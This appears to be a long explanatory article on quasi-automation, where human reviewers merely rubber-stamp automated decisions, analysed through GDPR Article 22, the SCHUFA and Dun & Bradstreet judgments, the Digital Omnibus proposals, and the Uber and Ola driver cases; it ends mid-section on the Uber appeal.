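# Quasi-automation: human decision-makers who formally decide but lack real control

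## What quasi-automation is and why the law's dividing line matters

Quasi-automation is an arrangement in which a computer system settles a decision about someone and a person's only role is to approve the result, without weighing the case. A bank may use it to refuse a loan, an employer to dismiss a driver, or a border force to select a traveller for a search. An employee, the reviewer, formally takes the decision, but the outcome would have been the same without the reviewer. Ben Wagner (2019), a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, defined quasi-automation in *Liable, but Not in Control?* as the inclusion of humans as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise automated decision system.

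Legislators have written special rules for decisions that machines make alone. Quasi-automation got its name because Wagner observed that these rules stop applying once the deployer (the organisation that uses the system to decide about people) adds a person to the process, even one who can only approve. The decision is made much as before, but the people it affects lose their protections against automated decisions, and the reviewer may have to answer for errors they had no real chance to catch. Wagner traced this second problem to "binary liability", the assumption that either a human or a machine must be at fault, never both.

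Keeping a human in the loop (requiring a person to act before an automated output takes effect) began as an engineering idea. In 1951 Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, published a list of the tasks that people do better and those that machines do better, and counted judgment among the abilities that seemed unique to people. Forty years later Charles Billings argued that automation in aircraft should remain one of many resources for an operator who keeps responsibility for the whole. Wagner found the same idea in human rights documents, including his own Council of Europe study, which held that discretion cannot be automated. All of this assumes that the person in the loop will check something. Wagner objected that existing legal rules rest on that assumption even where the person has no means of checking.

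### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a social benefit is a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

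A deployer may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

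Other articles of the GDPR add rights to information. Under Articles 13 and 14, the deployer must tell people that it takes solely automated decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain what the consequences may be. Under Article 15, people can ask for the same information. A lender must tell applicants which characteristics mainly counted, where the data came from and why they were relevant, but it doesn't have to publish its algorithm. It is less clear whether a rejected applicant can also demand an explanation of their own refusal. The regulation's preamble mentions such an explanation but Article 22 does not, and scholars have argued about it since before the GDPR took effect.

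All these rights apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If one human click were enough to take a decision out of that category, any deployer could avoid these rights by adding that step. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body through which the EU's data protection authorities coordinated their views until 2018, addressed this problem in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The guidelines rule out what they call fabricated human involvement. If an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. To take a decision outside Article 22, the oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

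The reviewer also has to look at the evidence. The authorities' draft of October 2017, which Wagner quotes, called for the reviewer to consider "all the available input and output data". In the final version of February 2018, they changed this to "all the relevant data", which leaves a deployer more room to argue about what is relevant.

On this reading, Wagner's claim that the rules do not apply to rubber-stamped decisions is too strong, though Wagner acknowledged that the authorities shared the concern. The claim is more accurate as a description of practice. The guidelines are advisory, and the word "meaningful" does not appear in Article 22. The deployer also makes the first classification itself, usually without oversight. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule on the article's scope until 2023, in the SCHUFA case about credit scores.

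Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions or only lets people object to them. The Article 29 Working Party read it as a general prohibition that protects people whether or not they invoke it. It argued partly that the preamble lists cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are not allowed in other cases. Meyer responded to the Working Party's draft guidelines in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*, arguing that this reading did not seem to match the regulation's text. The disagreement matters for quasi-automation because someone who believes a human turned them down has no reason to object to automation, so a right that works only on request would rarely help them.

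The dispute reopened in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the package would shift Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, sets out a compromise draft that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that a deployer could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. Member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council in October 2026, while the European Parliament had yet to settle its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A wider contract exception would weaken one motive for quasi-automation, because a lender that may automate openly has less use for a token reviewer.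 But the lender would still owe applicants the safeguards, and could use a token reviewer to appear not to owe them.

### One lender, three set-ups

To see what is at stake for a loan applicant, suppose a lender receives 400 online applications a day. Its software scores each applicant using the application form, past account conduct and public insolvency records, and recommends accepting or refusing the application. The lender can organise the rest of the process in several ways.

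With full automation, the software sends the refusal by itself. This is a solely automated decision, so the lender needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception is the obvious one to use, but the lender would have to show that automation is necessary and that no effective, less intrusive method exists. It must also tell applicants about the automated decision and its logic. A rejected applicant can ask for a human to look at the case again, give their side (for example, that a missed payment was the bank's mistake), and contest the result.

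With quasi-automation, the lender hires one reviewer to confirm the recommendations. The reviewer clears all 400 applications in an eight-hour day, an average of 72 seconds each. The screen shows a name, a score, the recommended answer and a button to confirm it. The applicant's payslips are in another system that the reviewer cannot open. Overriding a recommendation requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, and the reviewer attempts it about once a month. The refusal letter carries the reviewer's name, and the lender states in its privacy notice that it makes no solely automated decisions.

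With decision support, the reviewer weighs the score alongside other evidence. The reviewer has the payslips and the applicant's own account of any gaps, can telephone with questions, and may lend despite a poor score without asking anyone. At 20 minutes per application, a reviewer handles 24 a day, so the lender needs 17 reviewers instead of one. A lender might therefore prefer the cheaper arrangement and call it decision support.

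The table compares the applicant's position. Quasi-automation has two columns because that position depends on whether one accepts the lender's classification or applies the regulators' test.

| | Full automation | Quasi-automation, as the lender classifies it | Quasi-automation, under the Article 29 Working Party test | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender needs an Article 22 exception | Yes | No | Yes | No |
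| Right to be told of the automated decision and its logic | Yes | No, only good practice | Yes | No, only good practice |
| Right to human intervention and to contest the decision under Article 22 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Right to see the data and the score, and to correct errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person weighs the case before the refusal | No | No | No | Yes |

Applicants not covered by Article 22 still have rights. The lender must make clear that it profiles them and bases decisions on the profile. They can obtain the data that went into the score, have mistakes corrected, and object to the processing if the lender's legal ground for it is its own legitimate interests. The lender probably must also carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. The Article 29 Working Party noted that this duty covers decisions "based" on automated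 evaluation, not only those based "solely" on it, and added that the assessment should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. That record would be a good starting point for a regulator investigating the lender.

Applicants under decision support have the same short list of formal rights as applicants under quasi-automation, whose decisions the lender rubber-stamps. But under decision support a person has already considered the applicant's case, which is what Article 22 is meant to secure. Applicants under full automation can have a person consider their case afterwards. If the lender's classification stands, applicants under quasi-automation don't get this at any stage.

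Under the regulators' test, that classification should be rejected. But the rejected applicant has a letter from a named employee, while the 72-second figure is in the lender's logs. Without that figure, the applicant cannot easily tell which rights apply and is unlikely to request a human review of what looks like a human decision. It is hard to judge how closely real lenders resemble the invented one. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025), who studied humans in the loop in consumer credit, noted that there is little empirical understanding of the conditions that shape such decisions.

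### Seven criteria and a question of degree

To tell quasi-automation from real human decision-making, Wagner proposed seven criteria, each of which points in a particular direction:

1. Time. The less time the reviewer has for the task, the more likely quasi-automation becomes.
2. Qualification. The less qualified the reviewer is for the specific task, the more likely it becomes.
3. Liability. The more legal liability falls on the reviewer when something fails, the more likely it is that the deployer put them there to absorb it.
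4. Support. Psychological and other help with work that is distressing or demands intense concentration counts against quasi-automation.
5. Adaptation. The more the reviewer has to adapt to the system, when the system should have been designed to serve the reviewer, the more quasi-automated the process is.
6. Information. The reviewer must have access to everything relevant to a correct decision, so missing information points towards quasi-automation.
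7. Agency. The reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome and should regularly use it. A reviewer who almost always agrees with the machine probably has too little.

Most of these criteria are matters of degree. Even information and agency, which read like requirements, can be partly met, since a reviewer may see half the file or need permission for only some overrides. Wagner gave no thresholds or weights. Suppose the hypothetical lender gives its reviewer access to the payslips, then drops the supervisor's approval, then hires a second reviewer, which doubles the time for each case to 144 seconds. Each step moves the process towards decision support, but the list doesn't specify which step is enough to make it decision support.

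No single criterion can settle the matter either. An average of 72 seconds per application, for example, doesn't show that the reviewer rushed the hard cases. Suppose that 380 of the 400 applications are plain cases that take 30 seconds each. They use up 3 hours and 10 minutes, which leaves the reviewer over 14 minutes for each of the 20 hard ones. That might be a sensible way to work, provided that the plain cases really are plain and that the reviewer, not the software, sorts them. An investigator would need the time spent on each case, not just the average.

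A low override rate is similarly ambiguous. The reviewer may lack the power or the nerve to disagree, or the software may be right nearly all the time. Telling these apart requires evidence of what reviewers do when the software is wrong, such as whether they catch applications with known errors.

Liability is the oddest item on the list, because people who truly decide, such as surgeons, also carry it. Wagner argued that people with more agency should accept more liability, and that those with little agency should not have to bear much. Heavy liability alone is therefore weak evidence of quasi-automation. It becomes suspicious when it falls on someone who has 72 seconds to decide and no access to the file, so this criterion depends on the others, although the list doesn't make that explicit.

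Formal authority to override a system may also fall short of real control. A witness made this point to Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, citing the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. The crew might have been able to press a button to override the automated system, but it was unclear whether that gave them sufficient control. The witness linked meaningful decisions to having enough time to understand them, enough training and enough support, three of Wagner's criteria.

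Such a scale fits badly with a rule like Article 22, which treats a decision as either solely automated or not. Wagner wanted lawmakers to address this by setting minimum standards. If human review fell below them, the presence of a person would no longer excuse the deployer, and the rules for full automation would apply. He hoped employers would then give reviewers more time, training and authority, if only to avoid that classification, and that working conditions would improve as a result. The incentive is plausible, but it works only if someone sets the minimum, which the article does not do. Regulators have since drawn up more detailed lists of features to look for.

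### Hidden human labour, the reverse deception

Companies also mislead people in the opposite direction, by selling human work as automatic. Wagner gives the example of a voicemail service whose customers believe that advanced artificial intelligence transcribes their messages, when call-centre workers in the Philippines type them. Many supposedly automatic systems run only because people behind the scenes correct the machine's mistakes or replace its decisions.

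This differs from quasi-automation, although in both cases a company misdescribes who does the work. The call-centre worker produces the result and gets no credit for it, while the lender's reviewer gets the credit, and perhaps the blame, for a result that software produced. The harms also differ, since strangers listen to voicemail customers' messages without their knowledge, whereas loan applicants do not know that nobody has read their file.

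A company that exaggerates the human role in an important decision can hope to escape Article 22. Exaggerating the machine's role brings no benefit under that article and may expose the company to duties it would not otherwise have, so the motive is more likely to be commercial, such as wanting to look more advanced than it is. Disclosure would help in both situations, but rules against rubber-stamping would not help the voicemail customer.

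### The term in later legal writing

Legal scholars took up the term within a few years. Enarsson, Enqvist and Naarttijärvi drew on it in *Approaching the human in the loop* (2022), a study of "hybrid" decision-making, in which people and algorithms both contribute, across policing, social welfare and online moderation. They added a point that Wagner had only touched on, which is that organisations keep people in the loop partly because of legal duties. The law therefore helps to create arrangements that are then hard to classify under it. They also argued that data protection law is not enough to classify these arrangements. A welfare office, for instance, has duties under constitutional and administrative law that a social media company does not, and it may breach them by relying on a token reviewer, whether or not Article 22 applies.

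Umeå University's *HYDE* project, on human agency and the rule of law, continues this line of research in law enforcement, welfare and online moderation. It aims to clarify what responsibilities the human users of such systems have. Wagner returned to the subject in *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025), an editorial introducing research on the difficulties of human participation in automated decisions.

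*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) examines the reasons for wanting such a right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that Article 22 has failed on all of them. It proposes that the law foster human agency through additional or different mechanisms, because humans in the loop can no longer secure it alone. This goes further than Wagner, who also wanted more human agency but sought it mainly through the reviewer's working conditions. If Adam-Prassl is right, giving the invented lender's reviewer 20 minutes instead of 72 seconds would not be enough.

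## A credit score that settles the loan: the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after the German agency that produced the credit score at issue. The court paid far more attention to that score than to the person at the bank who acted on it.

SCHUFA is a private company that sells banks and other businesses information about people's creditworthiness but does not lend money itself. This information includes a score that estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate the score, SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the rest of the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court identifies only as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about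 her.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and outlined its method. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

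In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a solely automated decision. SCHUFA argued that the question was no longer relevant, partly because it had already erased the disputed score, but the Court answered it on 7 December 2023.

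### A gap between two companies

The Wiesbaden court worried that if the lender alone took a "decision", OQ would have been unable to get a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no duty to explain the logic, because that duty comes with taking an automated decision. The lender might have had the duty, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

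Unlike the invented lender, SCHUFA had a second company, the bank, between its software and the refusal letter. An employee of the bank took the final decision, according to Noguera (2024) in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. Noguera added that companies in the market had generally believed that a human step at the end kept Article 22 from applying, even if the employee relied heavily on the score.

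Very little is known about this employee. The Court's account of the dispute refers to the lender only as a third party and doesn't cover how long anyone spent on OQ's application, what they could see, or whether they had the authority to lend despite the score. Wagner's seven criteria would therefore be almost impossible to apply to the case, but the Court was able to decide it without them.

### How the Court reached its answer

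In paragraph 43, the Court of Justice said that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and in paragraphs 44 to 46 the Court read the word broadly. It relied on the regulation's preamble, under which a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The Court concluded that the word can cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation, even when that result is only a probability.

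The Court dealt with the second condition in a single paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question had described the score as the product of automated processing. This step is important because, once the score itself counts as the decision, anything a bank employee does comes afterwards and cannot make the score less automated.

The third condition was harder to meet, because a score is not itself a refusal of a loan. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient (paragraph 48). The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, at the very least.

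In paragraph 50, the court concludes that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit. In its formal ruling, the court holds that the agency's scoring falls under the article where the third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The test has since taken its name from that phrase.

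The Court thus placed the decision earlier than the parties had, at SCHUFA's calculation. It did not hold that the bank's refusal was void, or that a human decision becomes automated when the human relies on a machine. In paragraph 63 it discussed the bank's own act only on the assumption that Article 22 might cover it, and did not decide whether it does.

The court classed only the score as solely automated, and it did so without examining the human's role. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, summarised the ruling more broadly, as holding that a process remains solely automated even with a human added, as long as the human's decision draws strongly on the system's output. That broader rule would be close to what Wagner wanted, and to the Article 29 Working Party's test for fabricated human involvement.

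Under paragraph 64, SCHUFA may not produce such a score unless one of the article's three exceptions applies and it provides the required safeguards. The ruling gives the lender no new duty, and it did not get OQ a loan. If SCHUFA appoints someone to reconsider a score, that person can correct the figure but can't approve the loan, so an applicant whose score is corrected would still have to go back to the bank.

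The only exception the Wiesbaden court considered was authorisation by national law. Germany has a provision on credit scoring, but it regulates the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it could authorise their production. The Court of Justice listed what such a law must contain, including sound statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination, and at least the right to human intervention and to challenge the decision. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German provision met those requirements.

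The judgment also settled whether Article 22 is a general prohibition. The Article 29 Working Party had read it as one, but Meyer had doubted that the text supported this. In paragraph 52, the Court held that the article lays down a "prohibition in principle" and that it can be breached even if the affected person does not invoke it.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court gave no figure and used three expressions ("draws strongly", "determining role" and "in almost all cases") that need not mean the same thing. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with scores below its cut-off fits all three. If another lender refuses 70 of every 100 low scorers and 30 of every 100 other applicants, it arguably draws strongly on the score, but a low score doesn't lead to refusal in almost all cases.

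The result of the test may also differ between applicants to the same bank. The finding in paragraph 48 concerns people whose scores were too low. A good score may only get an applicant to the next stage, where the bank looks at income and existing debts. If the bank then refuses the loan because of those debts, it is hard to argue that the good score determined the outcome.

Like a low override rate, the finding about "almost all cases" does not by itself show that the score influenced the decision, which is what "draw on" means. Refusals would follow the scores almost as closely if a reviewer read every file and independently reached the same answer.

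Genicot argued in Verfassungsblog that, under the Court's reasoning, whether a score is a decision depends on what the buyer does with it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that treats it as the only criterion but not at one that treats it as one factor among several. This creates a practical problem for the agency, which has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data but can't know how each buyer will use the score. Employers and insurers use credit scores too, which makes it even harder to predict how a score will be used.

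An agency might respond by having its customers promise not to rely too heavily on its scores. It could then argue that Article 22 does not apply, but the argument would hold only if the customers kept their promise, which the agency may be reluctant to check.

Genicot suggested treating every credit agency score as a decision, however it is later used, and pointed to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. That act requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are used. Genicot's proposal would remove the uncertainty. But the American rule only requires disclosure, while Article 22 also prohibits the scores it covers unless an exception applies. Extending a prohibition to scores that nobody relies on would be a much bigger step than extending a right to information.

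### Is a score really a decision?

One can object that the Court stretched the word "decision". A forecaster who predicts rain does not cancel the match, even if the organisers nearly always follow the forecast. SCHUFA similarly argued that it made a prediction and somebody else chose what to do about it. Genicot accepted the result but noted that the Court seemed to have swapped two of its conditions. It asked under "decision" whether the subject was creditworthiness, and under "effects" whether the score actually determined what happened to the applicant, which sounds more like a question about who decided.

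The judgment also weakens the word "solely". Almost any process that involves people has some part that runs without them, and if that part can count as the decision, the word excludes very little. The main limit on the article's reach is then the requirement that someone draws strongly on the result, and those words do not appear in Article 22.

The Court of Justice replied in paragraphs 61 to 63 that treating scoring as mere preparation for a decision would create a risk of circumvention. The article's requirements might not apply to a process that significantly affects people, because a different company completed the last step. The gap that worried the Wiesbaden judges would then remain open. The Court also argued that a broad reading suits the rule's purpose of protecting people against the particular risks of automated processing, such as discrimination.

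This is a good argument for the result, though it rests more on consequences than on the ordinary meaning of "decision". The comparison with the forecaster also weakens once the organisers have a policy of cancelling whenever the forecast is bad, because the forecast then settles the matter. Even so, the organisers chose the policy. Genicot observed that many lenders automatically refuse anyone whose score falls below a threshold, but the lender sets that threshold. The Court placed the duties on the company that can explain the score, which makes sense if the aim is an explanation. It offered less to an applicant who thinks the score is accurate but the bank's cut-off is too high.

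### What happens inside German banks

The finding that low scores almost always lead to refusals came from one court in one dispute. Züger, Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin and the University of Hamburg studied how German lenders work more generally. They covered only consumer loans of up to about one million euros, because banks involve more people in larger loans.

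The researchers began with published material and then held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit agencies, research, consumer advocacy and other organisations. They then interviewed 19 experts in 13 sessions. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, representatives of SCHUFA and staff of BaFin, the German financial regulator. The researchers used this material to model the lending process and identify what influences the people in it.

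They found that the bank's software combines its own data on the applicant, such as income, spending and account history, with an outside score, usually SCHUFA's. It then shows the front-desk adviser a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the adviser must contact a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and decides largely independently of the software. The interviewees said the software follows fairly simple rules set by management and uses no machine learning, although some of the staff who used it called it AI.

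Staff can also depart from the recommendation or bypass the system. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment was easily enough to cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled an employee manually processing a home loan for parents on parental leave because the case did not fit the system.

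Discretion doesn't always help the applicant, because employees can also use it to override a favourable result. An adviser to business customers complained of colleagues who turned down a sound applicant because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A financial researcher reported that one lender will reject a consumer loan if an employee has a bad feeling about it, even when the application looks good on paper.

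A credit risk expert told the researchers that "people make the decisions". This claim and the Wiesbaden court's finding could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Advisers might occasionally approve an unusual case while nearly everyone else with a low score is still refused. To settle the question, we would need to know how often staff approve a loan after a red light, but Züger and colleagues report no override rates. They also rely on experts' accounts of the process, and people who work for lenders have some reason to emphasise human judgment. The study is good evidence that real decisions can happen in these banks, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

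It does suggest that quasi-automation may be better assessed for each role than for a lender as a whole, since a single assessment would hide differences between staff. An analyst who takes on a yellow case has room to decide and appears to be using decision support, while an adviser at the same bank who relays red lights all day may be rubber-stamping.

The study also considers how employers reward reviewers, which Wagner's criteria don't mention. Bonuses based on the volume of lending give employees a reason to take risks, while bonuses based on accurate forecasts give them a reason to be cautious. The bank's attitude to mistakes also matters. If a wrong decision can seriously harm an employee's career, following the recommendation may be safest, even for someone with full authority to override it.

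### When one firm both scores and decides

The traffic light also complicates the "draws strongly" test. The bank combines SCHUFA's score with its own data on income and spending, gets a red light, and the adviser refuses the loan. If the red light depends mostly on the bank's data, SCHUFA's score may not have played a determining role, because the adviser acted on a result the bank produced itself.

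The ruling may not cover a firm that calculates its own score. The Court answered a question about a credit agency that sends a score to a third party, and its argument about circumvention refers expressly to cases where "three stakeholders are involved". Part of that argument also does not apply when there is only one firm, because a bank that calculates its own score can explain it.

On the other hand, the Court's broad definition of "decision" does not depend on who calculates the score. A low score has the same effect on an applicant whether it comes from another company or from the bank itself. A ruling limited to outside agencies would also be easy to avoid, since a large bank could build its own scoring system and have an employee confirm the results. The Court's reasoning probably extends to such a bank, but the Court did not decide the point in this judgment.

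The invented lender does its own scoring, so its applicants' legal position is less certain. They can invoke the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, but these are only advisory. If the lender had bought its scores from an agency and followed them just as closely, the applicants could have relied on a binding judgment, though mainly against the agency.

Noguera expected the interpretation to spread to other fields that rely heavily on automated results, including health, insurance, housing and employment. In many of these fields, the same organisation produces the profile and acts on it, so the question about a single firm will matter at least as much there as in banking.

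### What the agency has to explain

The SCHUFA judgment established that a credit agency can owe people an explanation. In February 2025, the Court ruled on what that explanation must contain in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In a passage that Züger and colleagues quote, the Court held that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

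A complicated formula does not meet this standard, because most people could learn nothing from it. A company also cannot simply refuse by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ. It has to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

This partly gives the experts in the lending study what they wanted. Many of them thought consumers know too little about the criteria for credit decisions, both in general and in their own case. An applicant who learns that an old unpaid bill lowered the score can check whether the bill was really unpaid. But the right applies only to automated decisions, so a lender with a token reviewer can still claim that it owes no such explanation.

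### The Digital Omnibus and the wording of Article 22

The judgment interprets a text that the EU may soon change. In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as a permission, so that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" but "only where" one of the same three exceptions applies.

Logically, little would change despite EDRi's objection, because automated decisions outside the list would remain unlawful, as they are under the Court's reading. But the opening sentence would no longer contain the word "right", and a company might try to use that in court. The wider contract exception is a more substantial change because it would remove an obvious objection to fully automated lending.

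The Commission's draft also appears to contain a drafting error. It merged the article's first two paragraphs but did not update the paragraph on safeguards, which refers to exceptions listed in "paragraph 2". Read literally, the right to human intervention would have referred to a list that was no longer there.

The proposal has made uneven progress in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. On 20 February, the country holding the presidency circulated the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22.

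The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise text, had brought back an amendment by 21 May. The text restores the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions and corrects the slip by rewriting the paragraph on safeguards to match the new numbering. But its preamble keeps the Commission's wider contract exception.

That exception could matter to credit agencies as well as lenders. It covers decisions necessary for a contract between the person and "a data controller", who may not have to be the company that calculates the score. An agency might therefore argue that its scoring is necessary for the loan contract between the applicant and the bank. It would still have to show necessity, but the fact that a bank employee could assess the applicant without a score would weaken its argument less than it does now.

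Neither the Commission's version nor the May text defines "solely" or sets a minimum for human involvement. Both keep the terms that the Court interpreted in 2023, so its reading would presumably carry over. It would presumably also remain unclear how much a lender must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly", so a lender with a token reviewer would be no easier to classify than before.

The member states' ambassadors considered a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a negotiating position two weeks later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The Council published the position on 21 October (Council of the European Union, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). According to White, its main points include keeping the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and setting new standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing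 details that identify people. The wording on Article 22 in the 179-page text may have changed again since May.

Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done when Rijo wrote on 25 October. By then, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. The privacy group noyb rated 248 of the centre-right EPP group's amendments as weakening privacy. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording, and credit agencies have to follow the Court's interpretation of it.

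## Drivers dismissed after a fraud flag: the Uber and Ola cases in Amsterdam

The Court of Justice could decide the SCHUFA case without examining the bank employee who acted on the score. Two courts in Amsterdam had to examine the reviewers much more closely, because the ride-hailing company Uber argued that its employees, not its software, had dismissed the drivers suing it. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this argument in March 2021. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal considered the same review team and rejected the argument for three of the four drivers.

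The drivers came from Britain and Portugal and sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported them. Both courts also ruled on related claims about other automated decisions at Uber and its competitor Ola.

### How Uber closed an account

Uber's process started with software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary on the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber told the Court of Appeal that repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time, for example, was a sign of possible "cancellation fraud", as Biber recounts in *Between Humans and Machines* (2024).

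A flag could lead to a warning and a temporary block on the account. The case then went to Uber's Operational Risk team in Kraków, Poland. According to Uber's description, summarised in De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, employees investigated the facts, following internal protocols and using their own knowledge and experience, and could confirm the fraud or rule it out. Uber said the protocols required them to look beyond the information from the software, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account permanently.

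On paper, this is a long way from the invented lender's lone reviewer. Either of Uber's two reviewers could stop a dismissal by disagreeing.

Uber then sent each of the four drivers a message saying it had closed their account for fraud, but only one message described the alleged conduct. Uber told each driver that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate the account. The drivers said they had no chance to give their side or contest the decision with Uber, so they could only challenge it in court.

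A temporary block stops a driver from earning before any reviewer has finished with the case, and a driver who first learns of the accusation in a final message can't correct it in time. Suppose a driver cancels five rides in an hour because the car keeps overheating. Uber has a record of the cancellations but doesn't have the mechanic's bill. Two reviewers could study Uber's records carefully, agree, and still dismiss an honest driver.

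### Why the same review passed in 2021 and failed in 2023

The District Court ruled on Uber's dismissals in two separate cases in early 2021, with opposite results. On 24 February, it held that Uber had dismissed six drivers solely by automated processing and ordered the company to reinstate them. The court gave this judgment by default, without hearing Uber's side, so it is weak evidence of how the reviewers worked. Uber later said it had only just found out about the case because the union's lawyers had not followed the proper procedure, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021).

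In March, Uber did defend itself against the four drivers, and this time it benefited from a rule of evidence. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat one party's statement as proven if the other party does not contest it. The drivers did not contest Uber's account of the risk team, so the court accepted it and found that Uber had not taken solely automated decisions. The drivers therefore had no right to an explanation of the software's logic. According to the trade site Pitane Blue, however, the court ordered Uber to show two British drivers the data that had led to their exclusion.

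Gellert and colleagues thought the case was clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. But a second decision-maker doesn't help the driver if both defer to the same fraud flag.

Uber maintained that one or more people in Kraków had manually investigated every case. Unlike the lower court, the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this human review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It noted that Uber's privacy statement described the deactivation of fraudulent users as automated decision-making, and that Uber had worded its dismissal messages very generally.

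The two rulings differ more on proof than on law. The District Court had an uncontested description of a procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that people had made a difference in these particular cases. The Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the employees in Kraków did more than click through the files without thinking, but it did not establish that this was all they did.

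Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Dutch law professor's site, raise the question of whether the appeal court partly reversed the burden of proof. Dutch law normally requires a party who relies on a fact to prove it, and the drivers claimed that no human had really decided. If the court did shift the burden, it had a good practical reason. Drivers cannot know what happened in an office in Kraków, whereas Uber has the logs, protocols and employees. But a company with careful reviewers could then lose because it kept poor records.

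Uber continued to defend its process after the appeal, saying in a statement quoted in *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023) that its Trust and Safety teams had reviewed the drivers' accounts and that the court had confirmed that humans carried out the review. This is true in the narrow sense that the court did not deny that employees had handled the files. Uber added that these teams were specially trained to spot behaviour that could affect rider safety, but the drivers had been accused of fraud.

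### What the judges wanted to know about the reviewers

Uber most obviously lacked evidence that its risk team had talked to drivers before deciding their cases. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal ruling, Uber provided no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a warning and a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of that contact. Uber also did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about the three drivers whose claims succeeded.

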